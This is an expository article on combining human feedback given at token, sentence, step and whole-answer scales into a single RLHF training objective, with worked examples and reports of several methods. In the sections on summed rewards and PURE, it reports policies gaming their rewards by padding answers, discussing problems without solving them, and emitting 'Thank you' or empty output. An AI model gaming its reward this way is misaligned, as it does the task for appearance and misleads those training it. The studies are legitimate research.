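# Combining human feedback given at several scales into one training objective

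## Feedback at several scales and the problem of combining it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT, trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can specify good behaviour in advance, such as what makes an answer helpful or a room tidy. People can judge units of very different sizes. A reader can underline one wrong word, tick a reasoning step, rate a single reply in a conversation, or say which of two finished essays is better. The training algorithm can only maximise one quantity, so someone has to decide how to combine these judgements into it. This is difficult because a person can approve of most parts of an answer and still reject the whole answer.

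### From judgements to a reward

The system being trained is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. A language model's actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A *trajectory* is one complete run of behaviour, such as an answer, a conversation or a robot's attempt at a task. A *segment* is a part of a trajectory that someone judges on its own.

The usual method, which Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model until it answers questions instead of just continuing text. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they prefer. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model, now called the *policy*, writes new answers. The reward model scores them, so no person needs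 to read them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers the first of two answers is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

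In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same score, about 73% if it leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so the scores have no natural zero, and a score of +2 does not mean "good". That makes it awkward to add such a score to a mark that does have a zero.

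The same formula works for segments. In simulated walking, driving and manipulation tasks, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, replaced the single score with a sum of rewards $\hat r$ over the steps of each segment $\xi$:

$$P(\xi^1 \succ \xi^2)=\sigma\Big(k\Big[\sum_{t}\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_{t}\hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big]\Big),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and a larger $k$ stands for a judge who errs less. The judgement covers a stretch of up to 50 steps, yet the reward lands on single steps. That transfer depends on an assumption, namely that the worth of a stretch is the sum of the worth of its steps, and a good deal of the later disagreement is about whether people judge that way.

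An *outcome reward* is a score for the whole trajectory or its final result. A *process reward* is a score for an intermediate step, and a *process reward model* learns to predict such scores, typically from labels marking each reasoning step as correct, neutral or incorrect. As Lambert describes it, an "outcome reward model" in the strict sense estimates, at every token, the probability that the final answer is right. To train it, developers copy a single label for each answer onto every token in that answer. A model can therefore score individual tokens even when only whole answers have been judged.

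### What the algorithms do with the reward

Write $r_t$ for the reward that arrives at step $t$. The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of rewards from there on:

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Developers using RLHF for chatbots nearly always set $\gamma=1$, which means no discounting. Lambert explains that the score applies to the whole response, so discounting would give early tokens less credit for no principled reason. He thinks discounting may matter again for agents that browse, run code and take other actions with separate consequences.

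The *value* $V(s)$ of a situation is the return the policy can expect from it on average. The *advantage* $A_t$ of an action is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. Training changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

which makes an action more probable when its advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. Everything people think about an answer has to pass through those advantages. *Credit assignment*, the work of finding out which parts of a trajectory earned or lost its score, comes down to giving each token the right one.

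Two algorithms dominate the experiments in this field, and they handle credit differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to estimate $V$ at every token. It then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\big)\big],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. The clipping stops the push on a token once its probability has already moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the desired direction.

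If the only reward comes at the last token and $\gamma=1$, every token has the same return, so differences in credit can come only from the value model. In an example from Lambert, an answer ends with a score of 0.73 while the value estimates along the way climb from 0.45 through 0.55, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.71 to 0.73. Subtracting each estimate from 0.73 gives advantages of 0.28, 0.18, 0.11, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. These differences between tokens come from a network's estimates of how the answer was going, not from token-level feedback. If rewards also arrive along the way, the returns themselves differ. For example, a reward at the end of the second sentence counts towards the returns of tokens in the first two sentences but not the third.

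Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the value model. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and answer $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

When GRPO uses one reward for a whole answer, every token in the answer gets the same advantage. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes this for agents that act over several turns, where reasoning and action tokens all receive the same value for the entire trajectory. GRPO can also use step rewards, in which case a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised step rewards still to come, so a bad final step lowers the advantage of every earlier token.

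Both algorithms usually carry a penalty for drifting from the starting model, since a policy that chases a learned score too far tends to find behaviour the score overrates, a failure that goes by the name of *reward hacking*. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the common form, which folds the penalty into the reward:

$$r(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

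Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the trained model close to it. On average the penalty equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO normally adds a separate term to the loss. So even basic RLHF combines a score for the whole response with a penalty for each token, though the penalty does not come from human feedback.

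### The scales and forms of judgement

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions. One is temporal granularity, which they treat as a spectrum from a single action through segments and whole episodes to the agent's behaviour in general, as when someone tells a household robot "I have no complaints about your work". For text and conversation, six points on this spectrum recur.

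| Scale | Unit | A judgement at this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A word or piece of a word | This name is wrong |
| Span | Several words in a row | This claim has no support |
| Sentence | One sentence | True, but beside the point |
| Step | One move in a chain of reasoning, or one action | This equation follows from the last |
| Turn | One reply in a conversation | It should have asked a question first |
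| Whole | The complete answer, conversation or episode | This answer is better than that one |

Some of these boundaries come with the text, but others have to be chosen. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that someone must decide what counts as a "step" before any step can be scored.

Judgements also take different forms. A *mark* is a plain verdict such as +1 or −1, and a *rating* is a number on a longer scale. A *comparison* says which of two things is better, and a *correction* supplies an improved version. Metz and colleagues show in simulations how each form can train a reward model. They fit ratings from 1 to 10 by minimising the squared error between the rating and the sum of a segment's step rewards. They turn each correction into a comparison in which the improved segment beats the original, and fit these and the ordinary comparisons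 with the Bradley-Terry model. A rating sets a level while a comparison gives only a difference, so two judges who agree completely can still give the algorithm numbers that make no sense when added together.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) argues that early human labels for steps and tokens showed dense rewards could work, but that such annotation takes too much labour to produce the amount of data used in training today. This makes it appealing to have language models write the step labels instead.

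### Two answers on which the scales part

To see the difficulty, suppose someone asks how many minutes there are in three and a half hours. Answer A reads, "An hour has 60 minutes. Three hours have 180. The half hour adds 20, so the answer is 200." A rater marks its sentences +1, +1 and −1. The last sentence contains the conclusion, so the rater gives the whole answer −1. Answer B reads, "The answer is 210 minutes." The rater gives +1 to both its single sentence and the whole answer.

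The sentence marks for each answer sum to +1. If those sums were used as Bradley-Terry scores, the predicted chance of preferring B would be 50%, though the rater would pick B every time. Under GRPO, the tie leaves neither answer above the group average, so the pair provides no training signal. Training on the overall judgements separates the two answers, but GRPO then gives all of A's tokens the same negative advantage, which makes the policy less likely to write A's two true sentences.

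Small technical choices also change the result. Applying a discount factor $\gamma$ per sentence gives A a return of $1+\gamma-\gamma^2$, which exceeds B's return of 1 for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. Discounting breaks the tie in favour of the wrong answer because A's error comes last. Adding a constant $c$ to every sentence mark gives A a total of $1+3c$ and B a total of $1+c$, so the winner depends on where the rater sets the zero point.

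All six judgements in this example are reasonable, and the problem comes only from adding them together. In other cases the judgements themselves conflict, and the reason they conflict matters.

One cause is noise. The same rater may mark the same sentence differently on another day because they are tired or hurried. In their survey, Metz and colleagues distinguish this variation across repeated measurements from cases where two sources value the same thing differently. Collecting more judgements reduces noise, at least when the errors have no common direction. The distribution of errors also matters. Some simulations flip a fixed 10% of preference labels, whereas Metz and colleagues add noise to the underlying reward, which mostly flips labels between segments of nearly equal value.

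Ratings at different scales can also conflict because they use different criteria. If a rater marks sentences for truth and the whole answer for usefulness, an answer made of true sentences can fail even when the rater has made no careless mistake. Asking again will only produce the same conflict, so someone has to decide how much each criterion counts. It also matters which tokens receive credit from each reward. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) observes that when training spreads several rewards evenly over an answer, most of the credit on any given token comes from rewards unrelated to it, and this share grows with each added reward. Its method keeps the advantages of an even-spreading baseline and changes only which tokens receive them. That change alone gave better average results on all three tasks and all six models in the comparison.

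Marks on a step can also differ in time horizon, since they can judge the step itself or what it will lead to. Lambert notes that the labels for process reward models generally record whether a step is correct, which may not show whether the solution is on the right path. A correct line of algebra that leads to a dead end earns +1 but has a low value. Conversely, when a robot drags a chair into the middle of the room to reach a stain behind it, the step looks bad but has a high value. Neither repeating the judgment nor weighting the criteria better settles such cases, because the judge doesn't know what comes next.

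Much of the experimental evidence cannot distinguish these causes because no people took part. Automatic checkers or learned models often supplied the feedback instead. Metz and colleagues generated six types of feedback for ten simulated environments from each environment's known reward function. They sorted returns into ten bins to make "ratings" and used expert policies to supply "corrections", so all six types reflected the same criterion. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) includes a baseline in which a language model reads a conversation and assigns each turn a share of the final reward. Such experiments can show that an algorithm makes good use of finer signals, but testing whether people's finer judgements fit their overall ones requires feedback from people.

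Five ways of combining the feedback follow. Developers can add up the local scores, as in Fine-Grained RLHF, or divide an overall score among the parts. They can use local scores to guide learning without changing which policy is best. They can also optimise only the human judge's approval of each step, relying on the judge to consider long-term consequences, or treat every judgement, at whatever scale, as evidence about one hidden reward. The choice depends on whether a single reward can fit all the judgements, whether people's local and overall judgements agree, how much finer feedback helps learning, and what happens to a policy when a process reward model's scores conflict with the final outcome during training.

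## Scoring the parts and adding the scores

The most direct way to use local judgements is to give each part of an answer its own reward and have the training algorithm add the rewards up. One advantage is that local questions are concrete. Two readers can check whether a sentence contradicts its source, but to decide which of two essays is better, they may have to weigh a factual slip in one against a missing point in the other, and careful readers can weigh those differently. A local mark also locates the error, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer the location from many scored answers. Marking the parts adds little work, since anyone comparing two long answers has to read both closely anyway. The drawback, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, is that denser rewards may miss global quality, even though they speed up learning.

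*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this case, called Fine-Grained RLHF, and compares it with training on overall preferences.

### What the annotators marked

The main task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, T5-large, on 1,000 examples and had it answer the remaining questions. Fifteen workers who had passed a qualification test then highlighted three kinds of error:

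- text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent
- facts that the passages contradicted or did not support
- information that the passages contained but the answer left out

The workers checked facts only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. For comparison, workers from the same group judged pairs of whole answers. Each task took about six minutes per question.

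Two workers independently marked 300 of the answers. They seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed in 83% of cases on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, in 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and in 85% on whether the whole answer was complete. Wu and colleagues therefore used those three units for the rewards. Some of the agreement comes from chance, however. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, and two people applying that label at random at the same rate would agree 62.5% of the time.

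Wu and colleagues report that people agreed more on each kind of error than on which answer was better. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found the reverse. Their annotators highlighted whatever they liked or disliked in long answers. Agreement on the exact spans was negligible, while agreement on the better answer reached a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two results are compatible because CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask annotators to label every flaw, so annotators who left a span unmarked did not necessarily think it was fine. People seem to agree on parts when asked a fixed question about a fixed unit, and much less when they choose what to mark.

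### From marks to one reward

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gives every sub-sentence +1 or −1, and the factuality model does the same for every sentence. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single Bradley-Terry score. Each reward arrives at the last token of the unit it judges, so the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

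Here $R_k$ is one of the three reward models, $L_k$ is the number of units it judges in answer $y$, and $T_j^k$ is the position where unit $j$ ends. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. PPO then maximises the sum of these rewards.

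Wu and colleagues illustrate the formula with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The sample answer wrongly claims that it takes longer, then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence scores +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, the second scores +0.3 and +0.5, and the whole answer scores +0.3 for completeness. The total is +0.9, even though the answer gets the question wrong. In the same example, a reward model trained on overall preferences scores the answer at −0.35.

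A positive total does no harm by itself, because PPO compares each answer with what the policy usually achieves. If the first sentence had been true, the total would have been 1.9, so training still pushes the policy to correct it. Problems arise when answers differ in their number of parts. Under these weights, a true and relevant sentence adds 0.8, or 1.1 if a comma splits it in two. A true but irrelevant sentence without a comma gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, which raises the total by 0.2. With a comma, it loses 0.6 instead, which lowers the total by 0.1. This effect is unintended and arises because one model scores each sub-sentence while another scores each sentence.

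Wu and colleagues chose the weights themselves rather than getting them from the annotators. They fixed the weight on factuality at 0.5, searched over values for the other two, and kept a combination under which all three rewards rose during training. That is a sensible engineering choice, but it doesn't establish how much relevance people would give up for accuracy.

### What the training achieved

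A simpler experiment tested dense rewards on toxicity alone. The language model GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on human-labelled examples, supplied the reward. One version scored only the finished text. The other rewarded each sentence by how much it changed the score of the text so far, which divides a whole-text score among the sentences. To evaluate the models, Wu and colleagues took the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt and averaged the scores. The average was 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 with whole-text rewards and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The sentence-trained model also wrote more fluent text by an automatic measure. Perspective supplied both the training rewards and the evaluation scores, and the whole-text version trained under a stronger drift penalty (0.3 against 0.1), which Wu and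 colleagues chose to bring the two versions to similar fluency.

For question answering, workers compared answers from Fine-Grained RLHF with answers from preference-based training on 200 test questions. They found fewer errors of relevance and fact in the Fine-Grained RLHF answers, and rated them more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, they rated the Fine-Grained RLHF answers better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in 45%. That is 61 wins against 49, and tossing a coin for each of those 110 cases would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Fine-Grained RLHF improved what its rewards measured, but the evidence that people preferred its answers overall is weak.

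The reward models' accuracy supports the claim that narrow questions are easier to learn. The relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, but the overall preference model did so in only 57.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Lack of data does not explain the preference model's lower accuracy, since it had 14,981 training pairs against 6,821 for completeness. The comparison still somewhat favours the completeness model. Its training pairs came from a calculation of how much source material each answer shared with a worker's corrected version, and such a regular rule may be easier to learn than people's choices.

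The three rewards also conflicted. Relevance rose quickly for about 250 training steps and then fell, while completeness first fell and then rose. Lowering only the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 lengthened the average answer from about 75 to 110. It also raised the share of sentences that the factuality model accepted from 76% to 86%, because the policy copied more from the passages.

Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. Without the relevance model, the average answer grew from about 102 to 179 (apparently in tokens, with a cap of 200) as the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Copied sentences are usually true, so with no relevance penalty, each one raised the total. Without the factuality model, the average answer shrank to 78 and the policy invented facts. So the sum worked because the developers had found a penalty for each easy way of raising it.

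### Sum, mean and minimum

Adding the scores is only one way to combine them. In the earlier example about three and a half hours, answer A made two true statements and reached a false conclusion, while answer B gave only the right number. A could also include an unneeded true sentence, such as "A minute has 60 seconds."

| Answer | Sentence marks | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, −1 | 1 | 1/3 | −1 |
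| A with the idle sentence | +1, +1, +1, −1 | 2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| B | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the scores are added, one filler sentence turns a tie into a win for the wrong answer, and policies learn to pad answers this way in real training runs. Adding is reasonable when each part is useful on its own, as in a list of packing tips, where a tenth good tip helps and one bad tip doesn't make the others less useful. It fails for a calculation, where correct steps have little value if the conclusion is wrong.

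With the mean, B stays ahead however much anyone pads A, but padding still raises A's score. With $n$ idle sentences, A's mean is $(n+1)/(n+3)$, so 17 of them bring it to 0.9. An answer with the right conclusion and one false aside has a mean of 0, which is below even the original A. The mean also doesn't reward a policy for adding a second useful sentence once the first has scored +1.

The minimum ignores padding, and it suits reasoning in which one wrong step ruins the result. But an answer with one false sentence scores the same as an answer with ten. Adding a sentence can never raise the minimum, so saying as little as possible is safest. Scorer mistakes also affect long answers more. If the scorer accepts each true sentence with 90% probability and its errors are independent, an answer of ten true sentences has a 35% chance of having all of them accepted.

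### Training on the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained policies on the minimum with a method called PURE. Developers often use a process reward model after training, to pick the best of many sampled solutions, and they usually rank a solution by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues argued that training should pursue the same quantity. If $w$ is the step with the lowest reward among $n$ steps, PURE sets the return to

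$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w.\end{cases}$$

The worst step and all the steps before it share the blame, since the earlier steps led the policy there. Later steps get no blame because they can't change the minimum score.

Summing the scores gives the three sentences of answer A returns of 1, 0 and −1, so the first sentence looks good before any comparison with other answers. PURE gives all three a return of −1. This resembles training on the overall verdict, except that PURE would not penalize any sentence after the error for that error.

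PURE gets these returns without changing the rest of the training code. It multiplies each reward by a weight that grows steeply as the reward falls:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i.$$

When $T$ is small, the sum of the transformed rewards is then close to the minimum. Cheng and colleagues used $T=0.1$, which gives A's false sentence nearly all the weight. The return also stays within the range of a single reward, whereas a sum of the untransformed rewards can grow with each step.

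The step judgements came from a model that Cheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked the correctness of each step in mathematical solutions. They then trained the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on about 8,000 problems. The run that used summed rewards collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the policy's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to around 30, below the 39.5 it scored before this training. The sum had rewarded solution steps that discuss how to approach a problem and penalized flawed attempts to solve it, so the policy learned to discuss problems without solving them.

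Training with the minimum stayed stable for over 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3, though the five benchmark scores they list for that run average 48.3. Training only on whether the final answer was right also gave 48.3. On MATH-500, policies trained with process rewards reached the same accuracy as those trained only on final answers in about 30% of the steps. Adding an outcome reward based on correct answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of this gain came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

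Using the minimum step score only delayed reward hacking. At around step 270, the score from the process reward model kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its high scores for these openings could not reflect the lack of a solution afterwards. Taking the minimum also does not penalise an answer for having very few steps. In another version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average reward at every step, which penalised answers with more steps, and the policy put its entire output into one step. The outcome reward on a tenth of the problems kept training stable because it gives an empty answer no credit.

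Fine-Grained RLHF summed its rewards without collapsing, while PURE's summed version collapsed quickly. The experiments differ in too many ways to say firmly why, but the model in Fine-Grained RLHF had much less room to exploit its reward. Fine-Grained RLHF capped answers at 200 tokens, used a drift penalty of 0.3 and had a reward model that penalized irrelevant text. PURE allowed 8,192 tokens, set the penalty to 0.001 and scored only the correctness of steps.

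### Several criteria for each sentence

Different qualities may also need different rules, and a method that scores every sentence on several criteria has to choose among those rules. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) builds such a method on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta u_t$ as a token's reward, where $u_t=\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)$. It adds these rewards over each answer and puts the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula.

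In 2D-DPO, GPT-4 scores every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. The weights are 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The method then selects the best $N$ sentences of the chosen answer and the worst $N$ of the rejected one, where $N$ is the number of sentences in the shorter answer, and compares them in pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,r_{w,k}\sum_{t\in w_k}u_t-\beta\,r_{l,k}\sum_{t\in l_k}u_t\Big).$$

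Here $w_k$ and $l_k$ are the paired sentences from the chosen and rejected answers, and $r_{w,k}$ and $r_{l,k}$ are their weighted scores. If B is the chosen answer and A the rejected one, $N$ is 1. The method compares B's only sentence with A's false conclusion and leaves A's two true sentences alone, as it should. But this protection depends on the rejected answer being longer. If the rejected answer is shorter, the method selects all its sentences, and because the loss multiplies by $r_{l,k}$, it pushes down hardest on those with the highest scores.

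Li and colleagues asked five people to check GPT-4's scores on each of 500 samples. The share of scores accepted by majority vote ranged from 84.7% for completeness to 99.4% for safety. This is an easier test than comparing GPT-4's scores with ones people gave independently. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by another GPT-4 model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model won 29.4% of comparisons after ordinary DPO, 29.8% with sentence scores for helpfulness alone, and 30.3% with all five criteria. The margins of error are around two points, so those differences could be noise. The ordering was the same on two other benchmarks. A model with no earlier preference training gained more, from 3.7% with DPO to 6.9%.

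To rank whole answers for further rounds of training, Li and colleagues combined sentence scores differently for each kind of criterion. They averaged the scores for helpfulness and correctness, took the minimum for safety, and used the last sentence's score for completeness and clarity. The minimum suits safety because one dangerous instruction can make an answer unsafe, however harmless the rest is. Completeness builds up as the answer goes on, so the last sentence's score already covers everything before it. Averaging correctness is harder to defend, given what it does for answer A. *Focal Reward* (2026) holds the criteria and the judge fixed and studies only how to turn the separate scores into one reward.

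### Later ways to keep good parts from hiding bad ones

All these rules assume that someone can cut an answer into parts that make sense alone. In *Adaptive Dense Reward*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give the counterexample "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect". The sentence is true, but a scorer that judged only the words before the comma would punish it as false. In their tests on general tasks such as writing articles, step-level supervision was less accurate than supervision of the whole answer. Token-level rewards were noisier still, with variances 10 to 100 times higher. Their method therefore sets boundaries where a learned reward clearly rises above or drops below a threshold, and treats everything in between as neutral.

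CH-Wang and colleagues trained a model on successive rewrites of each answer instead of adding scores. A language model rewrote the answer one disliked span at a time, from left to right. Each version was paired with the one before it and marked as preferred, so every training pair compares two whole answers that differ mainly in one place. Annotators needed 455 seconds for a pair of answers, only 9% more than for a plain comparison. Four people then compared answers from the competing models in pairs. Based on their choices, the model trained on the rewrites had an Elo rating (the system used in chess) of 1634, against 1465 for training on plain comparisons. The test used only 40 prompts, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. Training on only the first and last versions of each answer did nearly as well, at 1612. The researchers also warn that a half-edited answer may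 be worse than the original, because its style or aims no longer fit together.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) had people label each span (a coding agent's response to one complete user request) as positive, neutral or negative. Their method, Span-KTO, makes positive spans more likely and negative ones less likely, and imitates the neutral ones. The loss passes each span through its own sigmoid $\sigma$, so the benefit of pushing any single span further levels off. The agent learns from recorded sessions and can't raise its score by writing more. Compared with plain imitation of the same data, Span-KTO raised the share of software problems solved from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark.

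A bad mark on a long span is a poor guide to its contents, because a response that fails its user still contains plenty of sound code and ordinary language worth learning from. A side experiment by the Qwen Team shows this. Leaving the negative spans out of imitation training lowered the average score from 41.8% to 37.2%, while reducing their weight slightly, to 0.8, raised it to 44.4%.

Other recent methods limit how much credit a response can get from its parts. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o replaces human annotators and marks at most two good and two poor phrases in each summary, so a longer summary can't get more marks at the labelling stage. *FACES* (2026), a method for emotional support conversations, turns segment scores into advantages for individual tokens, then shrinks the positive ones if the response's total reward is low compared with other responses to the same prompt. This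 would reduce the credit for answer A's two true sentences, but only if the total already ranked A below B. The two answers tie when their sentence marks are simply added, so the method would need an overall score from another source.

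## Scoring the whole and dividing the score among the parts

People can judge the whole answer instead of its parts and leave an algorithm to work out what each part contributed. The best reason to do this is that a part's value often depends on what comes later. A detective story may hide its main clue in a dull sentence about a train timetable. A clarifying question may look like a waste of time until it saves the user an hour of work. People can take this into account when they judge the finished story or conversation, but not when they mark each sentence as it arrives.

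The approach also requires no further labels, because developers already train a reward model on comparisons of whole answers and only need to divide its score. It reduces the reward for padding too. When theParts' scores have to add up to the overall score, a sentence that adds nothing receives part of the total without raising it, unless the reward model gives longer answers higher scores.

The trouble is that one number can't determine several. In the earlier example, the rater gave answer A −1 overall. Any three numbers that add up to −1 are a possible division among its two true sentences and its false conclusion. Here are three, with invented figures in the last two rows:

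| Rule | "An hour has 60 minutes" | "Three hours have 180" | "…the answer is 200" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Changes in a running score | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Unequal positive shares | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Dividing an answer's score equally among its sentences penalizes true sentences as much as false ones. A method needs some evidence of where the answer went wrong to divide the score more accurately.

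### Shares from attention weights

An early method took that evidence from inside the reward model. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes its output at the last token by mixing information from all the tokens before it. Attention weights set how much each token counts. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed a method called ABC, which gives each token a share of the final score in proportion to its attention weight. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* explains that this needs no change to how developers train the reward model.

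Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that attention weights may not reflect a token's effect on the score. A reward model may attend heavily to a token that hardly changes the score. Attention weights are also never negative, so every token in a badly scored answer gets some of the blame, as in the last row of the table.

### Changes in a running score

Another approach is to score the answer after each sentence and credit each sentence with the change. If $r(y_{\le k})$ is the score of the first $k$ sentences, sentence $k$ receives

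$$d_k=r(y_{\le k})-r(y_{\le k-1}),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}d_k=r(y)-r(\text{empty answer}).$$

The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so if an empty answer scores 0, the increments add up to the final score. The toxicity experiment with GPT-2 rewarded sentences this way. The best policy stays the same because the total doesn't change. This is a simple case of the policy invariance theorem in the next section.

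Suppose answer A scores 0 before it starts, 0.4 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and −1 at the end. The increments are 0.4, 0.2 and −1.6. The last sentence gets a lower score than the whole answer because its increment also cancels the 0.6 gained by the first two.

The algorithm may not train the policy on these increments directly. If it gives each sentence the sum of all rewards from that sentence on, the three sentences get −1, −1.4 and −1.6, and training makes even the true sentences less likely. The true sentences keep their positive credit only if the algorithm credits each sentence with just its own increment. Many PPO implementations have a setting, usually written $\lambda$, that moves between these two extremes. With a value model that holds the same running scores, $\lambda=0$ gives the sentences 0.4, 0.2 and −1.6, and $\lambda=1$ gives them the sums above.

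### Making the running score meaningful

The method also requires the reward model to score unfinished answers sensibly, and ordinary reward models don't. Their training uses only the output at the last token, so nothing ties the earlier outputs to quality. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* proposes a remedy called temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM). It trains the score of each unfinished answer to equal the expected score of the finished one:

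$$r(x,y_{\le k})=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{\le k}\big].$$

Here $k$ counts tokens. TCRM adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss, for both the chosen and the rejected answer:

$$0.01\sum_{k<K}\big(r_k-\mathrm{sg}[r_K]\big)^2+0.1\sum_{k\le K}\big(r_{k-1}-\mathrm{sg}[r_k]\big)^2,$$

where $r_k$ is short for the score after $k$ tokens and $r_K$ is the final score. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means "stop gradient", which tells the training code to treat the bracketed number as fixed. Training therefore moves early scores towards later ones and leaves the later ones alone.

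The 0.01 penalty compares each running score with the final score. Squared error is smallest at the average, so if half the answers that begin a certain way end at +1 and half at −1, the best score for that beginning is 0. The 0.1 penalty compares each score with the next one. If each score equals the average of the scores that can follow it, then every score, back to the first token, equals the average final score. PPO trains its value model with the same two kinds of comparison, which explains the paper's title.

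The experiments used a public set of preference pairs. Labels in such sets may come from people or from prompted language models. In the test of the running scores, the reward model picked the better of two answers after reading only the first half of each. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy on this test rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed almost the same (93.5% and 93.6%). The gain on half-answers was much smaller with the 1.7-billion-parameter version, from 52.3% to 57.6%.

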